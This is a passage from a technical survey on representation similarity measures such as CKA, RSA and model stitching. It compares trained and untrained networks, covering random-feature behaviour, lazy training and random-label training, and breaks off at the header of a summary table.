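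The four photographs show how this can happen. Suppose the second network needs the colour neuron $b$, but the first has only $[3a,c]$, which encodes species and location. A linear stitch cannot compute colour from these. But in these photographs $b$ equals $a$ times $c$, so a stitch that can multiply would reach perfect accuracy. The test would then rate the two layers as interchangeable, even though the stitch had computed the colour itself.

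*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that stitches trained for accuracy produced activations far outside the second network's normal range. The method also couldn't reliably identify corresponding layers, a test CKA was known for doing well on. The paper favors direct matching, which fits the stitch to reproduce the second network's own activations. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that output accuracy tests only the forward direction, from the stitch onwards. Output accuracy can therefore miss differences in which inputs produce a given pattern of activations at the stitch, so the paper proposes a measure that covers both directions.

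Stitching and similarity scores are partly related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that the similarity between two kernel tables limits how large the stitching error can be. To control for what the stitch itself contributes, the paper proposes also stitching from a randomly initialized network. If that combination classifies almost as accurately as the two trained networks stitched together, the high accuracy is no evidence that the first trained network learned anything similar to the second. Either the stitch learned the task, or the random layers preserved enough of the input for the trained layers to use.

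## What does an untrained network already do to its inputs?

Random weights preserve much of the structure of the inputs. Each neuron measures the input in an arbitrary way, but the random differences between neurons average out in a wide layer. This is easiest to see in a linear layer.

### Random projections

As shown earlier, a wide random linear layer nearly preserves the dot products among its inputs, so it also nearly preserves the distances between them. Let $x$ and $y$ be two photographs, written as lists of pixel values, and let $w$ be a neuron's random weights, with variance 1. The neuron's responses to the two photographs differ by $w\cdot(x-y)$, a Gaussian random number whose variance is the squared distance between the photographs. The square of this difference is a very noisy estimate of the squared distance, and averaging it over $D$ neurons reduces the noise. The typical error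 in the distance is a fraction $1/\sqrt{2D}$, or about 3% with 512 neurons. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so a layer of 512 neurons compresses it sixfold, yet all of the roughly 50 million distances among the 10,000 test photographs will almost certainly stay within 20% of their original values. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the number of neurons needed for a fixed accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs and doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

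### One random ReLU layer

Most networks follow the weighted sum with a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. In 2009, Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, worked out what a layer of infinitely many such neurons does to the dot products between inputs. If $t$ is the angle between $x$ and $y$, and $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ are the layer's activation patterns, then

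$$\frac2D\,f(x)\cdot f(y)\;\to\;\frac{\|x\|\,\|y\|}{\pi}\left(\sin t+(\pi-t)\cos t\right)$$

For two identical inputs, $t=0$ and the right-hand side is $\|x\|^2$, so apart from a constant factor the layer preserves the length of every input. Dividing by the lengths gives the cosine of the new angle $t_1$, in the form used by *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017):

$$\cos t_1=\frac{\sin t+(\pi-t)\cos t}{\pi}$$

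The new cosine depends only on the old one. For perpendicular inputs, $\sin t=1$ and $\cos t=0$, so the cosine after one layer is $1/\pi\approx0.32$, an angle of about 71 degrees. Putting that angle back into the formula gives a cosine of 0.49 after the second layer. Here are the cosines for four starting points, assuming infinitely wide layers.

| Cosine between the inputs | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 5 layers | After 10 layers |
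|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (opposite) | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Each column has the same order as the inputs. This always holds, because the slope of the new cosine as a function of the old one is $1-t/\pi$, which is positive for every angle $t$ below 180 degrees. If all the inputs have the same length, the order of the distances also stays the same. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap and RSA with Euclidean distance would then both give a perfect score of 1 between the raw inputs and any layer of an infinitely wide untrained network.

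The formula also doesn't contain the weights, so the CKA between two independently drawn networks approaches 1 as they get wider, as it does for random linear layers. This happens even though neither network has been trained and no neuron in one needs to have a counterpart in the other.

The slope is also less than 1 for any two inputs that point in different directions, so differences between cosines shrink from layer to layer, and they shrink fastest for inputs that are far apart. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, proved that such networks preserve distances, and argued that they also treat pairs from the same class differently from pairs from different classes. *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019) disputes that this makes random weights a universal method of classification. The formula gives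 a reason to doubt it too, because pairs from different classes usually have larger angles between them and so lose a larger share of their separation than pairs from the same class. For inputs of equal length, a pair with a cosine of 0.9 keeps 90% of its squared distance after one layer, a perpendicular pair keeps 68%, and an opposite pair keeps 50%.

### What the nonlinearity adds

A random ReLU layer changes how similar its inputs are to each other. Suppose the network receives each of the four photographs from earlier as two numbers, species and colour, with species three times as strong, so that the layer $[3a,b]$ is now the input. The black dog has a cosine of 0.8 with the white dog, −0.8 with the black cat and −1 with the white cat. After one wide random layer, these cosines become 0.83, 0.03 and 0.

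After we subtract each neuron's mean, species accounts for 84% of the layer's variance, colour for 9%, and location (the signal $c$ that separates indoors from outdoors) for the remaining 7%. A linear probe can predict location perfectly from the random layer, but no better than chance from the two input numbers.

This happens because a ReLU is the sum of two simpler functions:

$$\max(z,0)=\tfrac12 z+\tfrac12|z|$$

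The first half is an ordinary random projection, which passes on species and colour. The second half responds identically to an input and its opposite. In this example, the black dog and white cat are opposites, as are the white dog and black cat. The animals in each pair share a location, so the second half of each neuron responds to location. No one chose location as a useful feature, but a random nonlinear layer produces many combinations of its inputs, and some of them happen to matter for a task.

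The linear CKA between the input numbers and the random layer is 0.997, so the score gives almost no sign of the new signal.

### Many random layers

As the table suggests, all inputs become more alike with depth. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, studied how fast this happens in fully connected ReLU networks, where every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. For infinitely wide layers the angle between two inputs shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the number of layers. Real layers have a finite width $n$, which adds a further term. For small angles and wide layers,

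$$\ln\sin^2 t_{\ell+1}\approx\ln\sin^2 t_\ell-\frac{2}{3\pi}\,t_\ell-\frac2n$$

The last term shrinks the angle by an extra factor of about $e^{-1/n}$ per layer. The effect is negligible in a network of 10 layers with 1,000 neurons each, but in a network of 100 layers with 100 neurons each, it reduces the angle to about 37% of the infinite-width prediction.

The random draw of weights also matters more as depth increases. Jakub and Nica found that each layer adds random variation to $\ln\sin^2 t$, with a variance of about $8/n$ when the angle $t$ is small. Over 30 layers of 256 neurons, a size they also simulated with 5,000 random networks, this variation typically changes the angle by a factor of about 1.6. Two untrained networks of this shape can therefore have noticeably different similarity tables, so the claim that all untrained networks look alike holds only when the layers are much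 wider than the network is deep.

Shrinking angles don't necessarily lower CKA, because CKA subtracts the part of the activation pattern that all inputs share before comparing what is left. But they can make a network harder to train. Jakub and Nica trained 45 architectures ten times each on three image datasets, for one pass through the data. Test accuracy tended to be lower for architectures where their formula had predicted a smaller final angle.

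### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Cui and colleagues call the similarity among the inputs a confounder, because it makes two networks' tables agree whatever the networks compute. Their correction, as described earlier, subtracts from each layer's table $K$ the multiple $\hat\alpha$ of the input table $K^0$ that fits it best. With both tables read as long lists of numbers, least squares gives the multiplier:

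$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K^0,K\rangle}{\langle K^0,K^0\rangle}$$

CKA requires tables that could have come from dot products, so they can't have negative eigenvalues. Subtraction can give the remainders negative eigenvalues, so the procedure sets these to zero and rescales the rest before comparing the remainders with CKA.

For RSA, the procedure uses tables of distances and skips the repair, because a rank correlation works on any two tables. Rotation and uniform scaling still don't change the corrected scores if CKA uses a linear kernel and RSA uses Euclidean distance.

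Cui and colleagues tested the correction in several ways. In one test, they added increasing amounts of noise to the weights of a network trained on ImageNet and checked whether each noisier copy scored as clearly less similar to the original. In another, they fine-tuned pretrained networks on four kinds of image or four languages. They expected a network to change less when its new data resembled its old data, and measured the resemblance by how hard it was for a classifier to tell the two apart.

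| Test | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trained pairs distinguished from random pairs | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Share of noise levels ranked correctly, 19 kinds of corrupted photographs | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Share of noise levels ranked correctly, ordinary photographs | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Correlation with resemblance of the data, images | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Correlation with resemblance of the data, languages | −0.23 | 0.72 |
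| Correlation with differences in accuracy on corrupted photographs | 0.139 | 0.145 |

The correction helps most when the comparison involves several datasets. In the language test, plain CKA gave a high similarity between the original model and the model fine-tuned on Russian, although Russian was the language least like English in the test. Similarities among the Russian sentences used to compute that score had raised it. The test covered only four languages, and swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking of four lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.8, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The correction made almost no difference to predictions of accuracy on corrupted photographs.

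Cui and colleagues also describe where the correction shouldn't be used. They expect plain CKA to lead to similar conclusions when all the networks receive inputs from one dataset. In some neuroscience applications, the similarity among stimuli is part of what researchers want to measure, so removing it would be a mistake.

The correction does little in deep layers, possibly because many nonlinear steps have changed the input similarities too much for one multiplier to capture. Cui and colleagues tried subtracting the previous layer's table instead of the input's. In the fifth block of layers, this increased the share of trained pairs distinguished from random pairs from 4% to 78% when the random networks were trained networks with shuffled weights. The share stayed at zero when the random networks had heavy noise added to their weights instead. Subtracting the previous layer's table also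 removes whatever all the earlier layers contributed.

Another problem is that two infinitely wide untrained networks still have a corrected CKA of 1, because their similarity tables are identical and the correction subtracts the same multiple of the same input table from both. With the four photographs, the best multiplier is 0.5. The subtraction then removes species and colour completely and leaves only the location signal, which every wide random ReLU layer has.

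Cui and colleagues defend using a single multiplier by showing that adding squares and higher powers of the input similarities hardly improves the fit, but a good fit doesn't rule out this problem. In the example, location makes up only 0.6% of the sum of squares in the centered table. CKA divides by the size of the tables, so once the correction removes the rest, this small remainder determines the whole score. In narrower layers, random fluctuations can outweigh the remainder and lower the corrected score. The corrected CKA of 0.43 between the two randomized networks described earlier therefore doesn't mean that 43% of their similarity comes from something other than the inputs.

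### How useful are random features?

If random layers preserve distances and add new combinations of the inputs, a classifier trained on top of them should work reasonably well. Cho and Saul tested a version of this idea with infinitely wide layers. They gave the similarities that a random network would produce to support vector machines, which are classifiers that need only a table of similarities between inputs. The classifiers had to decide whether a rectangle was wider than it was tall in one set of small grey images, and whether a white shape was convex in another.

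| Classifier | Rectangles, error (%) | Convex shapes, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities from random layers | 22.36–25.64 | 17.15–20.51 |
| RBF kernel | 24.04 | 19.13 |
| Deep belief network | 22.50 | 18.63 |

A deep belief network is an early kind of deep network whose hidden layers were trained. The ranges cover different numbers of layers and activation functions, so the best values are higher partly because they were picked from many attempts. Still, classifiers using similarities from networks with no trained hidden layers could compete with a trained network on these tasks, although the classifiers learned from thousands of labelled images.

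*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) cites two similar results for convolutional networks. Jarrett and colleagues found that a linear combination of features from a random one-layer convolutional network performed comparably to fully trained networks. Saxe and colleagues found that training improved performance only slightly compared with changing the architecture. Both studies date from 2011 or earlier, before large trained networks became standard in image recognition, so they don't show that random features could match a current model.

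Zhong and Andreas tested how much a Transformer can do when most of its parameters are random. A Transformer language model passes the embeddings of its words or symbols through intermediate layers, and an output layer turns the result into a prediction. They left the intermediate layers at their random starting values and trained only the output layer and the embeddings, including those that mark position. In the parenthesis task, they trained about 90,000 parameters and left 25 million unchanged.

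The models had to do four tasks: find the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 199, find the value that had followed a given marker earlier in a sequence, add two ten-digit numbers, and decide whether a string of parentheses was balanced. The table gives the median test accuracy, in percent, of two-layer models. The width is the number of neurons that represent each symbol.

| Task | Embeddings and output trained, width 1,024 | The same, width 16 | Output only, width 1,024 | Everything trained, width 1,024 |
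|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 100.0 |
| Finding a value | 100.0 | 7.5 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100.0 | 26.6 | 27.3 | 100.0 |
| Balanced parentheses | 100.0 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 92.3 |

Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random model can already perform these tasks, and that training only has to find a suitable way to encode the inputs and outputs. The results for output-only training limit this conclusion. Training just the output layer is close to fitting a linear probe to an untrained network, and it fails on three of the four tasks. On those three, the network's responses don't contain the answers in a form that a linear readout can use until training changes how the inputs are encoded. For modular addition, the trained embeddings arranged the numbers in a circle, as fully trained networks also do, so part of the solution was learned from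 the data.

The random layers need to be wide because training has to find a few directions in which they happen to compute something useful. Zhong and Andreas tested this by training the embeddings of wide random Transformers to imitate small ones. The error rose sharply as the imitated model's width increased from 12 to 32, which suggests that random layers can perform only computations that need few dimensions.

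The gap between random and fully trained layers is large on other tasks. When the models had to memorize 262,144 arbitrary associations, the fully trained Transformer got 80.5% right and stored 2.9 bits per trainable parameter, while the one with random layers got 4.5% right and stored 0.4 bits. On simple children's stories, the model with random layers had a prediction loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for the fully trained model (lower is better). The random-layer model had a width of 512 but did only about as well as a fully trained model of width 32. It generated mostly grammatical sentences that stayed on topic but made little sense, and adding more random layers didn't help.

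*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) goes further and trains nothing, not even the embeddings. It proves that a prompt can make a Transformer with entirely random weights reproduce a kernel estimator, which predicts the output for a new input $x$ by averaging known outputs $y_i$, with more weight on examples that resemble $x$:

$$\hat y(x)=\frac{\sum_i k(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i k(x,x_i)}$$

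A Transformer's attention step already has this form, since it averages information from earlier positions, weighted by how well each matches the current one. The theorem concerns what is possible in principle. Any knowledge about the task must come from the prompt, because the weights contain none.

### Inputs or architecture?

The formula for wide networks separates three influences on an untrained network's similarity table: the original angles between the inputs, the way the architecture changes those angles at each layer, and the fluctuations caused by the random draw of the weights. These fluctuations are smaller in wider layers.

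The architecture of a fully connected network contributes little that is specific to images. Suppose we rearrange the pixels of every photograph in the same way, so that the pictures look like noise. The length of each photograph, treated as a vector, and the angle between any two stay the same, so an infinitely wide untrained fully connected network has the same similarity table as before. An untrained convolutional network would generally have a different table, because its filters combine neighbouring pixels and the rearrangement changes which pixels are neighbours. Comparing the convolutional network's tables before and after the rearrangement would measure how much its design depends on the layout of a photograph. Jakub and Nica cite a related finding by Nachum and colleagues that the rate at which inputs become alike in convolutional networks depends on the type of input.

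For Transformers, experiments by Zhong and Andreas offer some evidence that the architecture matters. Replacing attention with a plain running sum over earlier positions reduced accuracy to 18% on finding a value and 26% on ten-digit addition, but it still reached 97% on the parentheses task. They also compared their random Transformers with an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. With all its weights trained, the LSTM reached only 53% on ten-digit addition but at least 99.5% on the other three tasks. They didn't report results for an LSTM with frozen random layers, so we can't tell how much of the Transformer's advantage existed before training.

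## What does similarity between a trained and an untrained network show?

A low similarity score between a trained and an untrained network means that they represent the inputs differently in some way the measure is sensitive to, but the difference may have little to do with the structure of the training data. A high score means that the strongest signals in their representations agree. The trained network may still have learned its task through weaker signals or in its output weights.

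### CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and no training

In the best-known direct comparison, described earlier, Kornblith and colleagues found that early layers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 resembled each other far more than they resembled untrained ones. The networks used a ten-layer convolutional design that averaged 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The researchers computed linear CKA layer by layer on each dataset's test images, averaging over ten networks of each kind. The paper plots these scores without listing them, so readers can see the order of the scores more clearly than the size of the gap.

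The usual CKA formula overstates similarity in wide layers. This may have raised the score between the two trained groups, but it can't explain a low score with untrained networks. Sorting photographs into classes doesn't seem to explain the agreement between trained networks. Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA within each CIFAR-10 class for networks trained on that dataset, and the average was close to the score for all photographs together.

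Training therefore moved the early layers away from what the architecture and the photographs produce without training, and two different datasets moved them in a similar direction. This is less clear in the work of Davari and colleagues, who found fairly high CKA between the early layers of a trained and an untrained network. The two papers used different networks, and CKA depends heavily on the strongest few directions in each layer. Comparing the same layers with the raw pixels would show whether those directions come from the photographs.

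### Its own starting weights or another random draw?

"Untrained network" can mean the trained network's own starting point or a fresh draw of random weights. Let $X_1(0)$ be a layer's representation before training, $X_1(T)$ the same layer's representation after $T$ training steps, and $X_2(0)$ the corresponding layer of another untrained network. For a similarity measure $s$, the two comparisons are

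$$s_{\text{own}}=s\big(X_1(0),X_1(T)\big),\qquad s_{\text{other}}=s\big(X_2(0),X_1(T)\big)$$

The score $s_{\text{own}}$ measures how much training changed this particular network. The score $s_{\text{other}}$ also depends on how much two random draws differ from each other, and in narrow layers they can differ a lot. In the earlier example of random linear layers with 200 neurons, a layer that training left unchanged would have a debiased CKA of 1 with its own start and about 0.40 with another draw. Someone who had only the second score could easily conclude that training had transformed the layer. The two scores get closer as the layers get wider.

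A third score, $s(X_1(0),X_2(0))$, compares the two untrained networks and shows how much of a low $s_{\text{other}}$ comes from the random draw. Kornblith and colleagues plotted this comparison for an 18-layer network, next to the comparison between untrained and trained networks.

A network's own start allows a simpler comparison too. Neurons in different networks don't correspond, but neuron 5 after training is still neuron 5, so we can subtract the two representations directly:

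$$\frac{\|X_1(T)-X_1(0)\|_F}{\|X_1(0)\|_F}$$

This number can be large even when CKA is 1. In that case, the layer has rotated or grown as a whole without changing which inputs it represents similarly. If this number is small and CKA is near 1, the layer has barely changed.

The starting weights of a published model are often unavailable. When they are, the untrained network has to use new random weights drawn with the same initialization procedure as the published model, because weights of a different scale can produce different activations even before training.

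### Following a layer through training

Many studies compare each layer with its own final state instead of its initial state. Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a residual network (in which blocks of layers add their output to their input) on CIFAR-10, and used SVCCA to compare every layer at several points during training with every layer at the end. In both networks, layers near the input generally approached their final state first, although the very top layers didn't fit the pattern.

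"Freeze training" uses this observation to save computation. Each layer stops learning at a scheduled point, starting with the layer nearest the input. In a ten-layer network, the first layer would stop after a tenth of the training time, the second after two tenths, and so on. Over ten runs, freeze training used less computation than ordinary training and gave slightly better accuracy on new images. The early layers had therefore learned most of what the network needed from them by the time they stopped changing.

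Morcos and colleagues found the same order in LSTMs trained to predict the next word in two collections of text. In a deeper LSTM, the order was clear when they averaged the canonical correlations with projection weighting, but the unweighted mean gave a noticeably different result.

A high similarity to the final state early in training has two possible explanations. The layer may have learned quickly, or it may have started close to where it ended and learned little. To distinguish these, we need the similarity between the initial and final states, and can then calculate how much of the distance the layer has covered by step $t$:

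$$p(t)=\frac{s(X(t),X(T))-s(X(0),X(T))}{1-s(X(0),X(T))}$$

Suppose a layer has a similarity of 0.8 to its final state after a fifth of training. It has covered 78% of the distance if it started at 0.1, but only half if it started at 0.6. The low similarity between trained and untrained early layers in Kornblith and colleagues' networks suggests that those layers changed a lot, though this evidence comes from a different network and a different measure than the SVCCA result.

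Similar studies of language models rely on public checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. The Pythia models, for example, come in several sizes with checkpoints from the first step to the last. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) compares checkpoints of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with each model's final state. It uses the last batch of training text as input and measures what each attention step and each feed-forward step (the other main component of a Transformer layer) adds to the running total of activations. The running total also carries forward the word embeddings and everything earlier layers added, so it could look stable while a single layer's contribution was still changing.

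After 20% of training, the average CKA with the final state in the largest model was 0.8 for feed-forward steps and 0.7 for attention steps. In the two smallest models it was about 0.5. Earlier layers approached their final state faster in every model, and the larger models had higher averages because more of their later layers also approached their final state early. Diehl Martinez and colleagues included step 0, the untrained model, among their checkpoints, so their data could show how much of each score was present before training.

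*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) uses a different measure on the three smallest of these models. It builds a dictionary of activations for each layer at every 10,000th training step, then compares each dictionary with the one from the final checkpoint. Only the first two layers reached a similarity of 1 before the final checkpoint, and they did so in the last third of training. Among the later layers, the deeper the layer, the lower its similarity just before the final checkpoint.

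The two studies agree that early layers settle first and that small models take a long time to settle. But the time at which a layer settles does not measure how much it learned. Every layer has a similarity of 1 to its final state at the last checkpoint, whatever it has learned, and a layer can stop changing only because the training procedure has reduced the step size.

### Untrained language models can be more alike than trained ones

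Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and untrained versions of the same models. They gave the models 800 problems on mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They recorded the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each problem, and averaged the similarity over all 91 pairs of models.

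| Measure | Untrained with untrained | Trained with trained |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, $k=5$ | 0.592 | 0.435 |

The nearest-neighbour scores are better evidence, because the overlap expected by chance is only $5/799\approx0.006$. The usual CKA is harder to interpret because unrelated activations can score highly. With 800 inputs and layers of 4,096 neurons, a common width for models of this size, independent Gaussian activations would score about 0.84. Chance scores for real layers are lower, by an amount that may differ between trained and untrained models. CKA also depends on the number of inputs. On subsets of about 200 problems, the trained models had an average CKA of 0.83 to 0.90, well above their 0.612 on all 800.

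Usama and Chang conclude that training makes the models less alike, and that much of the similarity between trained models comes from their architecture. The table supports the first conclusion for these inputs, but not the second, because it doesn't compare trained models with untrained ones. In Mahner and colleagues' study of image networks, untrained networks were also at least as similar to each other as trained ones were, but what the untrained networks had in common was mostly different from what the trained ones had in common. The same could be true of the language models.

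Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, before any attention takes place, which suggests where the similarity between the untrained models might come from. They attribute the score to the models' different vocabularies, but standard CKA between unrelated embeddings would normally be somewhat above zero. A score of exactly zero would make sense if every prompt ended with the same token, because the embedding at that position would then be the same for all 800 problems.

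In that case, all differences between problems at the last position would come from attention to earlier words. With small random weights, attention is spread almost evenly over the earlier words, so an untrained model would compute roughly the average of their embeddings. Two problems that share many words or a question format would have similar averages in every untrained model. This explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to test by comparing how similar each pair of problems is in the untrained models with how many words the pair shares.

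### Learning with almost unchanged hidden layers

A network can go from chance to perfect accuracy without any change in its hidden layers. In the four-photograph example, a wide random ReLU layer already contains a weak signal that separates indoors from outdoors. Training only the output weights is enough to use that signal, and it leaves the hidden layer's similarity to its initial state at exactly 1.

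Something similar can happen when all the weights are free to change, if the network is very wide. This is called lazy training. It is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer of $D$ neurons:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}v_j\max(w_j\cdot x,0)$$

The weights $v_j$ and the entries of $w_j$ start as independent random numbers with variance 1. Suppose the input $x$ has length 1, and training has to raise the output for $x$ by 1 by changing only the hidden weights $w_j$. Gradient descent changes the weights of each active neuron in proportion to the neuron's effect on the output, so for some constant $c$

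$$\Delta w_j=\frac{c\,v_j\,x}{\sqrt D}$$

Inactive neurons don't change. About half the neurons are active, so if we ignore neurons that switch on or off during training, the output changes by

$$\Delta f=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{\text{active }j}v_j\,(\Delta w_j\cdot x)=\frac{c}{D}\sum_{\text{active }j}v_j^2\approx\frac c2$$

To raise the output by 1 we need $c=2$, so the weighted sum $w_j\cdot x$ of each active neuron changes by $2v_j/\sqrt D$. With 10,000 neurons, that is typically 0.02, compared with a typical starting size of 1. The output still changes by 1 because the small changes in about 5,000 neurons all push it in the same direction. As the width grows, the change in each neuron shrinks towards zero, and the CKA between the layer and its initial state approaches 1.

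The network has still learned from its data. When all the weights $\theta$ stay close to their starting values $\theta_0$, the output is nearly a linear function of the changes in the weights:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Gradient descent builds up $\theta-\theta_0$ from the gradients at the training inputs $x_i$, each multiplied by some number $\alpha_i$. Substituting this gives

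$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

The function $k$, which the untrained network determines, measures how similar two inputs are, and training doesn't change it. Everything learned from the data enters the sum through the training inputs $x_i$ and the numbers $\alpha_i$, which depend on the labels. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named $k$ the neural tangent kernel in a 2018 paper that Kornblith and colleagues cite on infinitely wide networks. In this regime, the trained and untrained hidden layers are nearly identical, so comparing them reveals almost nothing about the data, even though the trained network's outputs depend on it.

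Width alone doesn't make training lazy. If we divide the sum in $f(x)$ by $D$ instead of $\sqrt D$, and increase the learning rate to compensate, the same calculation gives $c=2D$. Each active neuron's weighted sum then has to change by about $2v_j$, however many neurons there are. That change is as large as the sum itself, so the hidden representation has to change substantially, which researchers call feature learning. The low similarity between trained and untrained early layers in Kornblith and colleagues' networks is a sign of feature learning, so lazy training doesn't describe those networks well.

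Lazy training also makes a common finding about width harder to interpret. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks at 13 widths, from a quarter to seven times the standard number of filters. Wider networks were more alike after training, and the correlation between the CCA distance within a group and its test accuracy was −0.96. The researchers had expected this from the hypothesis that large networks are more likely to contain a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights. But wider networks are also more alike before training, and if training changes them little, they will stay that way. Morcos and colleagues also mention the related theory of infinitely wide networks. Repeating the comparison with untrained networks of each width would show how much of the trend exists before training.

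### Small changes that matter

Similarity can also stay high when training adds a new signal to the hidden layer, if that signal is weak. Suppose training leaves all the old signals in a layer as they were and adds one new signal, uncorrelated with the others. Let $r$ be the variance of the new signal divided by the total variance of the old ones, and let $\text{PR}$ be the participation ratio of the old layer. The formula for linear CKA in terms of principal directions then gives

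$$\text{CKA}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2\,\text{PR}}}$$

If the participation ratio is 10 and a new signal has 5% as much variance as the old signals combined, CKA is 0.99, even though the network's entire ability to do its task could depend on the new signal.

*PRISM* (2026) reports high similarity of this kind in language models, though it compares stages of training and doesn't include an untrained model. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its answers score. The linear CKA between each model before and after this stage was above 0.998 for all three models and all three kinds of text tested, even in the layer that changed most. Yet the models solved more benchmark problems afterwards. Each CKA score used only 100 inputs, few enough to inflate the usual CKA, so the hidden layers may have changed somewhat more than the scores suggest.

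Mid-training, the stage before that, changed the representations more, and the amount depended on the inputs. In the final layer of a 40-layer model, the CKA between the states before and after mid-training was about 0.63 on mathematics problems but 0.89 on text from Wikipedia and the web. A high score on one kind of input therefore doesn't show that a network is unchanged on another. If the training data is unknown, it is hard to choose inputs that reveal what training changed.

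### Large changes that say little about the data

The formula for one added signal also shows that CKA can be low when little has changed. If the participation ratio is 10 and the new signal has as much variance as all the old ones combined, CKA drops to 0.30, although every old signal keeps its original strength. The new signal could be as simple as the strong response to blue backgrounds that Nguyen and colleagues found. Linear regression can distinguish this from a complete reorganization. If a regression on the trained layer predicts the untrained one almost perfectly, and there are many more inputs than neurons, training has added to the old representation without replacing it.

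Uneven stretching also lowers CKA but not mean CCA, so computing both measures can reveal that only the emphasis has changed.

Training settings also affect the final representation, even when the data stays the same. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and with different learning rates. The networks formed five clusters when compared by CCA distance. These clusters largely matched the learning rates, and one was very different from the other four. All 200 networks had similar training loss, and many had similar test accuracy.

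In *AL2*, El Helou, Dümbgen and Süsstrunk (2020) compared a layer with its own initial state. They trained two image networks from identical starting weights, one with an added penalty on large activations in the last layer before classification. The penalty grew stronger as training went on. They computed all 50 canonical correlations between this layer and its initial state at points between 10 and 750 passes through the data. On all three image collections, the penalty changed these correlations considerably. Canonical correlations don't depend on scale, so smaller activations alone can't explain the change. Two networks with the same starting weights and training images can therefore move away from their starting point in different ways.

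In another experiment, El Helou and colleagues gave 75% of the handwritten digits in a training set wrong labels. Without the penalty, the network classified 84.2% of the test digits correctly after 100 passes through the data, but only 25.8% after 700, when its error on the training set was almost zero. It had first learned what digits generally look like and then memorized the wrong labels. The network kept changing for hundreds of passes while it got worse at classifying new digits, so we couldn't tell how much it had learned about digits from how far it had moved from its starting point.

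### What random labels change

Training on random labels is a more systematic way to find out which changes depend on the labels. Maennel and colleagues found in 2020 that such training aligns a network's weights with the principal components of the inputs. They explain this with a symmetry argument about the first layer.

Suppose the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and we describe each input by its coordinates along the principal components, so that the coordinates are independent. The labels are random and have nothing to do with the inputs, and the starting weights have the same distribution in every direction. Now flip the sign of coordinate $i$ in every input. The flipped data has the same distribution as the original data, and flipping coordinate $i$ of the starting weights doesn't change their distribution either. Gradient descent on the flipped data, from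 the flipped start, produces the flipped version of the original weights. At every point in training, a neuron's weights $w$ therefore have the same distribution as their flipped version, and for any other coordinate $j$

$$\mathbb E[w_iw_j]=-\mathbb E[w_iw_j]=0$$

So the weights vary along the same axes as the inputs. Before training, they vary equally along every axis, but training can make them vary more along some axes than others, and the hidden layer then emphasizes the input features along those axes. With true labels, the argument would fail because flipping a coordinate would change the relation between inputs and labels. The argument holds only approximately for photographs because they aren't Gaussian.

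Networks trained on random labels still had a head start on new tasks after Maennel and colleagues controlled for changes in the overall size of the weights. Later layers could hide this head start if they had become too specialized for the random labels. A low similarity between an untrained network and one trained on random labels may therefore reflect real statistics of the images, even though the labels had no structure to learn. Whether this counts as learning about the data depends on whether we mean the images alone or their relation to the labels.

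The earlier comparison by Morcos and colleagues bears on how similarity relates to the labels. Networks trained on true labels and networks that had memorized scrambled ones differed in the output layer as well as in the later hidden layers. On the training images, networks within each group gave nearly identical outputs, because every network had learned its labels. On test images, only the true-label networks still agreed, because each memorizing network had stored the labels in its own way.

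The memorizing networks had all learned the same labels, so they contained a lot of information about their training data, but this didn't make their hidden layers more alike. Dissimilar representations therefore don't show that two networks learned from different data, or that they contain little information about their training data.

Deleting neurons can also distinguish networks that memorized their training images from networks that generalized. In work that Barrett and colleagues review, the memorizing networks lost accuracy sooner as researchers deleted more neurons. El Helou and colleagues found the same pattern within a single network, so the test doesn't need a second network for comparison. They plotted accuracy against the share of activations deleted, and the area under the curve fell from 0.35 to 0.15 as their digit classifier memorized the wrong labels.

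### Interpreting the results

The table below lists the main kinds of result and, for each, the additional comparison that would most help to interpret it.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open | Control that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
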